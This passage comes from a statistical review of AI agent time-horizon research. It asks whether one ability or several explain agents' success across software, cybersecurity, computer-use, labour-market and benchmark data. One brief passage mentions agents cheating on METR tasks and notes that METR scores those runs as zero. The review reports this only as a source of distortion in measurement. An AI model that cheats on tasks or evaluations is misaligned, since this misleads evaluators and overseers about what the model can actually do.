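A fault in the testing equipment could also make runs agree, though Zhao found no clear sign of one. Some of the remaining agreement could come from a curve with the wrong shape or from differences in discrimination that the fit leaves out.

When a domain has few tasks, unrelated quirks can look like a domain ability. If the quirks have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits from task to task, their average over 25 tasks in a domain would still have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, enough to change the agent's apparent horizon there by a factor of 1.4. More runs of the same tasks would not reduce this error, but more tasks would.

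### What a common slope implies

In his test on held-out task families, Barry compared about a dozen methods that differed in how they modelled the fall in success with human time. The logistic curve with a common slope for all agents had the lowest error on both of his measures. Barry also tried pulling each agent's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, and they were best when all agents shared one slope. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a common slope did better than separate ones on 11 of their 12 measures.

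Agents may still differ in slope. If two agents have true slopes of 0.5 and 0.7, they succeed on 73% and 80% of tasks two doublings shorter than their horizons. With a common slope of 0.6, the predicted rate is 77% for both, which is off by three or four percentage points. Separate slope estimates that were each off by 0.1 would be no more accurate. Barry's result therefore shows that any differences in slope are too small to estimate usefully from the available runs.

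This gives some support to a simpler description of agents, since it removes one way their curves could cross. But it doesn't show whether agents have different strengths in different domains. Every method Barry tried predicts success from human time alone, so each gives an agent the same chance of success on a cybersecurity task and a software task that take humans equally long. All of them would mispredict the success of an agent that is strong at cybersecurity and weak at software.

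Barry did not try a comparison with several abilities, though his procedure would also suit one. In his note, Claude Opus 4.6 scored unusually high on optimisation tasks, which hints at a domain ability, but a few tasks cannot show how general such a strength is.

### One scale across five benchmarks

METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a stronger test would use a wider range of work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted one ability per agent to METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks together. It used the two-parameter model and counted repeated runs as one success if at least half succeeded.

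The fit estimated the difficulty of tasks only from agents' successes and failures. Liu and colleagues then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the logarithms of their human times and found an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. This is strong evidence that tasks which take humans longer are harder for agents, because the fit did not use human times.

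An R² of 0.81 is compatible with large differences between tasks. If tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings of human time, from one second to 18 hours, the typical error would be about a factor of four, close to Moss's 4.7. R² is high because human times span a very wide range, and the same errors would produce a much lower R² over a narrow one.

Liu and colleagues then used the relationship from METR's tasks to predict human times on the other benchmarks. The last column shows how they could check these predictions. The middle columns show how many agents link the benchmarks in their data.

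| Benchmark | Kind of work | Agents shared with METR's tasks | Agents shared with SWE-bench Verified | Check against human times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 6 | n/a | Median predictions rise across four bands of human time |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 1 | 7 | R² of 0.45, with 92.3% of predictions within a factor of two |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | 0 | 10 | None |
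| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | 0 | 12 | None |

R² is lower on Cybench because the tasks in the analysis cover a narrower range of times, not because the predictions were worse. If 92.3% of the predictions are within a factor of two, the typical error is about a factor of 1.5, much smaller than on METR's tasks. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that no agent solved, because they could not reliably estimate how difficult those tasks were.

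The accurate predictions may be weaker evidence that cybersecurity has little domain shift than they seem, because Cybench and METR measure human time differently. Cybench records how long the first competitors to solve each task took, whereas METR times professionals who are new to the problem. If METR's professionals would take three times as long as those competitors, the same results would mean that agents succeed more often on these cybersecurity tasks than on METR's other tasks of equal human time.

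The predicted times for GDPval and MLE-bench were not compared with measured times. Liu and colleagues note that the MLE-bench predictions follow a sensible order, with longer times for winning a medal than for submitting a valid entry. GDPval's most common predictions fall between about 4 and 15 minutes, which looks short for tasks that professionals averaging 14 years' experience designed to reflect their real work. Agents might find this work unusually easy for its length, or the grading might be too lenient.

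Perfect predictions of human time would show that δ is near zero and the slopes are similar, but γ could still be far from zero. Liu and colleagues did not fit a second ability or test whether one would improve the predictions.

No agent has results on both METR's tasks and GDPval, so the data cannot show directly whether the same ability matters on both. The fit instead connects them through SWE-bench Verified. It uses agents that attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench to place SWE-bench on the scale, then uses other agents that attempted both SWE-bench and GDPval to place GDPval. This method works only if the same ability matters on all three, so the resulting scale cannot be used as evidence that it does.

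Liu and colleagues checked whether missing results made the estimates unstable by deleting a random half of the available results. The re-estimated abilities correlated at 0.99 with the original ones, and the re-estimated difficulties at 0.97. But the real gaps are not random, because whole combinations of agents and benchmarks are missing. Deleting results at random does not test what happens when a benchmark's only connection to METR's tasks is indirect.

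One ability might describe success on GDPval less well than success on METR's tasks. The typical discrimination was 3.92 on METR's tasks but only 1.10 on GDPval, so an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 50 on METR's tasks and by about 3 on GDPval. A one-ability fit tends to give low discriminations when success also depends on something else, which could be a second ability or noise in the grading. Noise is a serious possibility because Gemini 3 Pro graded the GDPval work without seeing experts' answers.

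The other sign is that Liu and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, whereas Epoch AI's index, which combines other benchmarks, put Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference. If so, the two agents have different strengths, but a single reversal between close competitors could also come from estimation error.

### Separate contributions from the language model and its software

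An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the language model tools and instructions. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the two contributions separately on four coding benchmarks. For language model m and scaffold s, their equation is

logit p = θ_m + θ_s − bⱼ

This model has two ability terms, but it adds them into a single ability for each agent. Suppose one agent combines a language model with ability 1.0 and a scaffold with ability 0.5, while another combines abilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Both total 1.5, so both have the same predicted chance of success on any given task. The two terms separate the language model's contribution from the scaffold's, but they cannot represent one agent being better at debugging and the other at optimisation. That would require terms that vary with the type of task.

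The split predicts results well for new combinations of language model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues hid agents whose language model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted their results. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

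| Benchmark | Task's average success rate only | Language model plus scaffold | One-ability fit that had seen the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |

Ge and colleagues also tried seven other ways of combining the contributions of the language model and the scaffold, including one in which some language models benefit more from a good scaffold than others. None predicted held-out results on SWE-bench Verified better than adding the two contributions. A good scaffold therefore seems to help different language models by similar amounts, at least on this benchmark. They warn that this may change as developers train models to work with particular scaffolds.

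Comparing their results comes closer to testing the single-ability assumption. When they fitted each benchmark separately, the AUC was 0.918 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and 0.916 on GSO, where agents must make programs run faster. When they gave each language model the same ability on all four benchmarks, the AUCs fell only slightly, to 0.913 and 0.912.

This is some of the better evidence that one ability explains agents' success across different kinds of coding, but it is limited. The data used for both fits included the results they predicted, and the two fits may have covered slightly different sets of agents. Much of the AUC also comes from knowing which tasks are hard, as the first column of the table shows, so moderate differences between agents' strengths may barely change it. Since all four benchmarks involve coding, the result does not extend to cybersecurity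 or general reasoning.

Scaffolds also affect comparisons between domains. If all agents share one scaffold in cybersecurity and a better one in software, their software results all rise, which looks like a domain shift. If only one developer supplies a specialised cybersecurity scaffold, its agents will appear to have a special cybersecurity ability. That advantage is real for people using those agents, but it may have little to do with the underlying language models.

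### Which task properties explain unexpected results

Many people who work with AI agents call them "spiky", meaning much stronger at some kinds of work than others. In June 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to identify what makes some tasks unexpectedly easy. The study used HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and left out the very short SWAA tasks, which recent agents nearly always solve.

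GPT-5.4 explored each task's environment and judged which of about 25 properties the task had. One property was whether the task was pure software engineering, rather than work with an important component of machine learning, cybersecurity, mathematics or another discipline. Others included whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled typical training tasks, and whether it needed new ideas.

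For each task, the researcher compared four agents' success rates with the rates their fitted time horizon curves predicted. Two of the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and two used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The researcher averaged the four differences and tested whether tasks with a given property had higher or lower averages than the rest.

The properties explained little. The three properties that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the wrong direction. In the wider set, only one property had a significant effect in the expected direction. Agents did somewhat better when they could solve a task by repeatedly combining known approaches, but this effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

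The study found no clear domain shift between pure software engineering and METR's other tasks, but it could not rule one out, because the confidence intervals were wide and the human completion times contain large errors. All the tasks are also graded automatically, so the study could not compare them with work whose quality is harder to check. The researcher still believes that agents' capabilities are uneven, even within METR's suite.

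The result provides even less evidence about separate abilities, because averaging across agents removes the differences between them. If pure software tasks raised the two Claude agents' success rates 20 percentage points above their curves and lowered the two GPT agents' rates 20 points below theirs, the study would find an average effect of zero, even though the two pairs of agents had clearly different strengths.

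The ratings had a similar limitation. GPT-5.4 gave one answer per task on whether it resembled the training data of frontier models in general. But developers train on different data, so a task may resemble one agent's training data but not another's. A single rating for all agents cannot capture this difference, which could be an important source of separate strengths.

An analyst could run a more relevant test on the same data by subtracting one agent's unexpected success on each task from another's, instead of averaging them, and checking whether the difference depends on the task's domain. For two agents with similar horizons and slopes, this would cancel most of the error in human times, which affects both agents in nearly the same way, and most of the task's unusual difficulty. In the example above, the difference between a Claude agent and a GPT agent would be 40 percentage points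 on pure software tasks.

Cheating could still distort this comparison. METR scores a run as zero if the agent cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly. An agent that often cheats on machine learning tasks could therefore appear to lack machine learning skill.

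## Time horizons measured separately by domain

Researchers can fit a separate time horizon to each domain instead of one horizon to a mixed set of tasks. METR made the first broad comparison across domains in July 2025, using nine existing benchmarks that ranged from science questions to driving. Later studies have examined cybersecurity and ordinary office and professional work.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

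Most public leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which cannot determine both the horizon h and the slope β. In those cases METR set β to 0.6, roughly the average on its own tasks, and searched for the h at which the predicted success rates averaged to the published score. It also allowed for guessing on multiple-choice questions, which the usual formula does as follows:

p = c + (1 − c) σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

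Here c is the chance of a correct guess. With four options, c is 25%, so a language model correctly answers 62.5% of questions at its horizon, rather than 50%.

On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the usual method's, and mostly within 25%. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high there, and the shortcut converted that score into a much longer horizon than the more detailed results supported.

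Time horizons on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own tasks were all 50 to 200 minutes or more, and doubled every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a desktop or websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, but were about two years behind those in the other domains.

At a slope of 0.6, a hundredfold gap in horizons is a domain shift of about −4 logits. The shift is better established than the gap, because the gap depends more on the slope. METR could not check the slope, since it had no success rates for individual tasks on either computer-use benchmark. For example, say every task on such a benchmark takes a person two minutes, and an agent with a 100-minute software horizon completes 30% of them. With a slope of 0.6, its computer-use horizon is 45 seconds, 130 times shorter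 than its software horizon. If the computer-use slope were 0.3, the gap would be 350-fold, and if it were 1.2, the gap would be 80-fold. In all three cases, the agent does about 4.2 logits worse on the computer tasks than its software curve, with a slope of 0.6, predicts for software tasks of the same length.

The human times came from very different sources. For OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations and increased it because people completed only 72% of the tasks. For LiveCodeBench, the researcher Thomas Kwa used how long similar problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. Such inconsistencies could produce a twofold or threefold gap between domains, but they are very unlikely to produce a fortyfold gap.

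Computer use therefore seems much harder for agents than human completion times suggest. OSWorld found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures it sampled. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original horizon study's main authors also blames poor perception. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

This may be only a domain shift, but if one developer solved the problem before the others, its agents could lead in computer use without leading in software. METR compared the general level and growth of horizons in each domain and did not test for such differences between agents.

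METR left a benchmark out of the main comparison if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25 logits per doubling of task length. This rule excluded Video-MME, a set of questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a fall of roughly 0.15 logits per doubling. Extending that line would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the benchmark. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question, and found little or no relationship between that amount and the model's success. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer, since people can skip through a video.

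### Three estimates for cybersecurity

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks, ranging from single terminal commands to competition problems that took up to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, compared with about an hour in METR's software results. At a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling of task length, this tenfold gap is a shift of −2 logits.

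Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a further study in 2026. It used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's doubling times of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

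The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly reports 80% horizons. Its May 2026 paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber time horizons between late 2024 and February 2026. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024.

| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of human times | Fastest competitors for 40 tasks, estimates for the rest | Professional security experts | Timed experts for over a third of tasks, expert estimates for the rest |
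| Limit on each attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on competition tasks | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Horizon | 6 minutes at 50% | About 3 hours at 50% | 16 minutes at 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AISI's 80% horizon is not directly comparable with the other two. At a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes.

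### Gaps that come from the test conditions

An agent can seem better at software or at cybersecurity depending only on the token limit. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about 6.5 hours on METR's tasks, according to AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex Hits 6.5-Hour Task Success Horizon per METR Analysis*. On Lyptus's cybersecurity tasks, its horizon was 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, about half its METR horizon, and 10.5 hours with ten million, about 1.6 times its METR horizon. METR gives models enough tokens on its own tasks for their performance to level off, so neither comparison is clearly the right one.

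Part of the rise to 10.5 hours may be luck. Lyptus reran only the tasks that the agent had failed, according to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so the reruns could only raise the success rate. If an agent had a 30% chance of success on each attempt, independent of earlier attempts, retrying its failures would raise its success rate to 51% even without extra tokens. The real effect is probably smaller, since repeated runs of a task usually have the same result.

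A token limit can also affect some agents more than others. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets, so its cap holds back the newest models most and makes progress in cybersecurity look slower than it is. A cap that applies only to cybersecurity tasks will make agents that need many tokens look weak at cybersecurity in particular, and an analyst could mistake this for evidence of a second ability.

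The choice of human experts, by contrast, changes all agents' horizons by the same factor. Peters took the times for his hardest benchmark, Cybench, from the first team to solve each problem in international competitions. He also used these times as reference points to estimate times for other competition tasks. METR's professionals would probably take much longer than those teams, and Peters thinks this could explain a large part of the tenfold gap. A factor of ten is plausible, given how much slower METR's contractors were than the maintainers of its own code repository.

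Most of Peters's other times were estimates that he made with help from a language model, and he is a software engineer, not a security specialist. Peters and Jack Payne later announced an extension with estimates from a security professional and two more benchmarks. Lyptus's study covers Peters's five benchmarks and the same two additions, and its human times are often longer:

| Benchmark | Human times in Peters's study | Human times in Lyptus's study |
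|---|---|---|
| NL2Bash (terminal commands) | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF (beginners' competition tasks) | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41 minutes |
| NYU CTF (university competition tasks) | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench (international competition tasks) | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

The two studies may not have used the same tasks from each benchmark, so the ranges are only a rough guide. But when tasks are assigned longer human times, every agent's horizon gets longer, so the rise from six minutes to three hours between the two studies reflects both progress and a change in the measurements.

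Human times are also often estimated rather than measured for the longest tasks, which matter most for the best agents. METR measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). AISI has six tasks of that length, with few human attempts. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons for 17 machine learning tasks, language models estimated the human times, and the author's estimates were available for only three tasks.

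### Labour-market tasks, where length matters little

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of work. It tested 41 language models on more than 12,000 examples of text-based tasks from across the US economy, based on the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. People with experience of the work rated the responses and reported how long each task takes. A response counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

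The log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans. At the average success rate of 60%, that is a drop of 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data and found a drop of 1.08 in log-odds, four times as steep. Leaving out the shortest METR tasks barely changed that slope.

In the units of the horizon fit, the slope on labour-market tasks is about 0.08 logits per doubling. METR's rule excludes benchmarks where most slopes are below 0.25, so it would almost certainly exclude these tasks. The steepest slope among the 22 job families is 0.12, for personal care and service. In half the families, the slope is not distinguishable from zero.

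A slope this flat makes a time horizon nearly meaningless. The fitted curve for all models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, but if success on every task rose by six or seven percentage points, it would cross at about 1,000 hours.

Differences between job families are just as hard to express in hours. Responses were acceptable 49.8% of the time in legal work and 68.4% of the time in construction and extraction, and tasks in the two families had similar average lengths. This difference of about 0.8 logits would change a horizon by a factor of 2.5 at METR's slope of 0.6, but by a factor of more than 700 at the slope for labour-market tasks.

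Errors in the reported times could flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the times would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. Barry's figures for METR's tasks imply a typical error of only about a factor of two. Mertens and colleagues favor a different explanation, that METR's tasks have more clearly defined right answers, while ordinary work is more varied and open-ended.

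The format may also matter. The language models received all the necessary information in the prompt, used no outside files or software, and had a 700-word limit. Long jobs often take people a long time because they have to gather information, coordinate with others and correct mistakes. A written exercise removes much of that work, so the results do not show that agents would find a real 20-hour job almost as easy as a one-hour one. Still, a time horizon measured on software tasks cannot predict success on this kind of written work, whether that success depends on one ability or several.

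### What different growth rates imply

A domain shift can explain why horizons differ between domains, so different growth rates are more informative, but only after an analyst has compared the slopes. If one ability affects every domain equally, a better agent gains the same number of logits in each. If the agent gains g logits a year, its horizon doubles g/β times a year, where β is the domain's slope. With a gain of 1.8 logits a year, the horizon doubles every four months in a domain with a slope of 0.6 and every eight months in one with a slope of 1.2.

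Doubling times can be misleading without the slopes, as the labour-market results show. Mertens and colleagues report that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with about every four months since 2024 on METR's tasks. Yet the log-odds of success rose about five times faster on METR's tasks. Three doublings a year at a slope of 0.6 add up to 1.8 logits, whereas 4.4 doublings at a slope of 0.08 add up to only about 0.36. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about flat curves and prefer to report the annual rise in the success rate, which was 8 to 10 percentage points.

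The fivefold difference contradicts the simplest single-ability model, in which every domain gains equally, but it does not establish a second ability, because noise in the human ratings could also weaken the effect of ability on the results. Noisy grading may have done this for GDPval in the fit by Liu and colleagues. Or writing an acceptable business document may depend partly on skills that improved more slowly than coding. An analyst would need the same models' results on both kinds of task to separate these explanations.

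Driving had the slowest growth in METR's comparison. METR estimated the horizon of Tesla's driving software from the distance between driver takeovers and found a doubling time of about 20 months. If one ability explained both this and the four-month doubling time on software tasks, the slope for driving would have to be about 3. METR assumed a constant risk of failure per minute, which gives a slope of only about 1 near the horizon and so predicts a doubling time of less than seven months. Driving has therefore improved more slowly than a single ability would imply. But this is little evidence on whether one ability describes agents, because Tesla's software is not a language model agent and does not appear in any of the other domains.

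The difference between AISI's doubling time for cybersecurity, 4.7 months, and METR's 4.2 months is too small to interpret. Over 15 months, the two rates produce horizons that differ by a factor of only 1.3. Leaving out one model at a time moved AISI's estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes METR's rate. AISI's estimate also fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months three months later.

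Estimates for cybersecurity also differ more from each other than from estimates for software. The cybersecurity horizon has doubled every five months since 2019 according to Peters and every 9.8 months according to Lyptus, although they used many of the same benchmarks. Much of the disagreement is about early models such as GPT-2, which has a horizon of 30 seconds in Lyptus but well under a second on Peters's trend. A difference this large between two domains would therefore be weak evidence of separate abilities unless the same researchers had measured both domains in the same way.

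Similar growth rates do not establish a single ability either. METR fitted each domain's trend only to models that set a new record in that domain. Suppose one developer always leads in software and another always leads in mathematics, and both improve at the same pace. The two trends would grow at the same rate, even though the developers' models have different strengths.

### The same agents in two domains

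Testing for separate abilities requires comparing the same agents across domains. If agents differ in only one ability and the slopes are equal, the ratio of two agents' horizons should be the same in every domain. A change in which agent has the longer horizon is stronger evidence against a single ability than a change in the ratio.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex have horizons on both METR's and Lyptus's tasks:

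| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | About 12 hours | About 6.5 hours | 1.8 |
| Lyptus's cybersecurity tasks, two million tokens | 3.2 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.03 |

Opus 4.6 has a clear lead over GPT-5.3 Codex on METR's tasks but almost none in cybersecurity. If the slope is 0.6 on both sets of tasks, the two leads differ by about 0.5 logits, or a factor of 1.8 in the horizon. One would expect this pattern if GPT-5.3 Codex were relatively better at cybersecurity.

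The difference could easily be due to chance, however. If all four horizons in the table had independent errors of the size usual for METR's estimates, about a factor of two in each direction, the double difference would have a standard error of about one doubling, slightly more than the observed 0.84 doublings. The errors are not fully independent because both agents attempt the same tasks, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise, according to the January 2026 note for METR. Even if the standard error were half as large, the difference would not be significant at the usual threshold.

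The horizons on METR's tasks may also come from slightly different calculations, because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure on 3 March 2026 and the 6.5-hour figure may date from before then. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, which would make a real difference between the domains look smaller. Lyptus's token limit could have held back one agent more than the other. The ten-million-token result does not show whether it did, because it covers only GPT-5.3 Codex.

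AISI's results on 70 cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty are consistent with Lyptus's near-tie. AISI groups Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex together as the most capable models of their time. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, performed about as well as they did at all four levels. This is evidence that the three agents' success rates fall in a similar way as cybersecurity tasks get harder, but not that the agents would perform equally well on software tasks.

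Peters found that the small model o4-mini had a slightly longer cybersecurity horizon than OpenAI's larger o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He found no obvious errors in the logs and thinks this apparent reversal is most likely due to chance. Each model attempted each task only once, and few tasks took longer than ten minutes, so a handful of lucky successes could have changed the order.

Mertens and colleagues cover the most models and domains, but publish mainly group averages. Newer models improved on older ones by broadly similar amounts in most job families. This pattern is consistent with a single ability that rises over time, but it cannot show whether models released around the same time have different strengths.

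They found that newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, but that the advantage of larger models over smaller ones was greatest on short tasks. Each tenfold increase in human time lowered success by 0.32 logits for large models and 0.23 for small ones. A single ability with equal effects at every length cannot produce this pattern. The departure is small, however, since a large model's lead shrinks by 0.18 logits, or about four percentage points, over a hundredfold range of human time.

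Claude Mythos Preview may be unusually strong at cybersecurity. Both it and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's earlier cybersecurity trend, but adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. A model that was far above the trend in cybersecurity and close to the trend in software would show an agent-by-domain interaction. However, a single model can have only a limited effect on a fitted trend, so the small change in doubling time does not show that Mythos Preview was close to METR's trend.

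Both sets of tasks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview well. It completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit, and METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. GPT-5.5 can't be used as a second comparison because METR has not published a time horizon for it.

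## Common and separate factors in wider benchmark collections

Few agents have comparable time horizons in more than one domain. Public benchmark collections cover hundreds of language models and many kinds of work that METR's tasks leave out, such as science questions, videos and office work. They usually contain one score for each model on each benchmark, such as 62% on a set of software problems.

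A benchmark score is more precise than any single task result because it averages over many tasks. If a model has an even chance of success on each of 100 tasks, its estimated logit has a standard error of 0.2. An agent-by-domain interaction of 0.3 logits is therefore large enough to show up in benchmark scores, though it is almost invisible in the residuals of any two tasks.

Benchmark averages don't show which tasks a model solved. The Phi and DeepSeek models, for example, would look equal in benchmark-level data, although they solved different BIG-Bench Hard questions. Most benchmarks also lack data on how long the tasks take humans, so their scores can't be used to estimate a slope or a time horizon. Leaked answers or a better scaffold can raise a model's score on one benchmark, so an analyst needs several benchmarks from a domain before concluding that the model is strong there.

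### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) puts models on a single capability scale by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it:

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the two-parameter item response model with whole benchmarks in place of questions. It can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

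The method assumes that a single number captures what a model can do. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they made the assumption for simplicity. The predicted scores still match the actual scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the method was fitted to those same scores, and the models range from very weak to very strong, so R² could be high even if models of similar overall capability had different strengths.

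The index also predicts time horizons, which were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60% of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 when GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is used alone. If the horizons were spread evenly over eight doublings, an R² of 0.85 would mean a typical error of almost a factor of two. That error would be small enough to distinguish a ten-minute horizon from a two-hour one, but too large to distinguish a one-hour horizon from a 90-minute one.

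### How much benchmarks have in common

Epoch AI also measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a subset in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Noise lowers both figures, which makes the gap between them look smaller. If all benchmarks in a category measured one ability equally well, the correlation between the abilities would be about 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. At that correlation, roughly one pair of models in six would swap order between two categories.

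Shared progress over time inflates both medians. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) finds that in another collection, release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor, or roughly 40% of the variation in all scores. If the share were the same in Epoch AI's data, the correlations among models released at the same time would be about 0.65 within categories and 0.47 between them. The ratio of the between-category correlation to the within-category one would fall to 0.72, and about one pair in four would change order.

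Factor analyses often find only one factor worth keeping. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which compares the real data with random data, kept one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Zhu found a similar result in 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, that had scores on all 12 of the study's benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Both studies took their scores from the leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

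These percentages are mostly another way of expressing the average correlation. If every pair of K benchmarks has the correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and Zhu's average rank correlation of 0.79, this gives 81%, close to the actual figure. The share cannot fall below 1/K, which is 25% for four benchmarks and 8% for 12. Comparing percentages from collections of different sizes can therefore mislead.

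Parallel analysis can miss a second ability even when it matters a good deal. Suppose four of the 12 benchmarks measure agentic work and the other eight measure something else, with correlations of 0.83 within each group and 0.72 between them. The two abilities then correlate at 0.87, so about one in six pairs of models would rank differently on them. The first two eigenvalues would be 9.55 and 0.75. Zhu's actual values were 9.53 and 0.91, and the second had to exceed 1.57 to count as a factor. Parallel analysis would therefore find only one factor in this example, because the two abilities are so correlated that the first component captures most of their variance.

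Earlier studies found different numbers of factors, but the first factor was consistently large. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a few principal components of benchmark scores to predict how models would do on other tasks, including agentic ones. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends heavily on the rule for deciding which to keep. One recent study used a lenient rule and kept eight.

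### Agentic work as the likeliest second factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The second component, which is borderline significant, has positive weights for tests of agentic work and computer use, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights for a video benchmark (−0.35), a visual physics test (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

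The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. The component therefore reflects differences between developer lineages as well as between kinds of work. Part of the component may come from how Epoch AI filled in missing scores. It used a weighted average from the five most similar models, which tends to make models from the same lineage look more alike than they are. This could matter because the component is borderline.

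Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without filling in missing scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

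A newer generation of models has a related split. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports separate versions of the index for the two subjects:

| Model | Overall index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170, a new record | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Below 170 | 167 |

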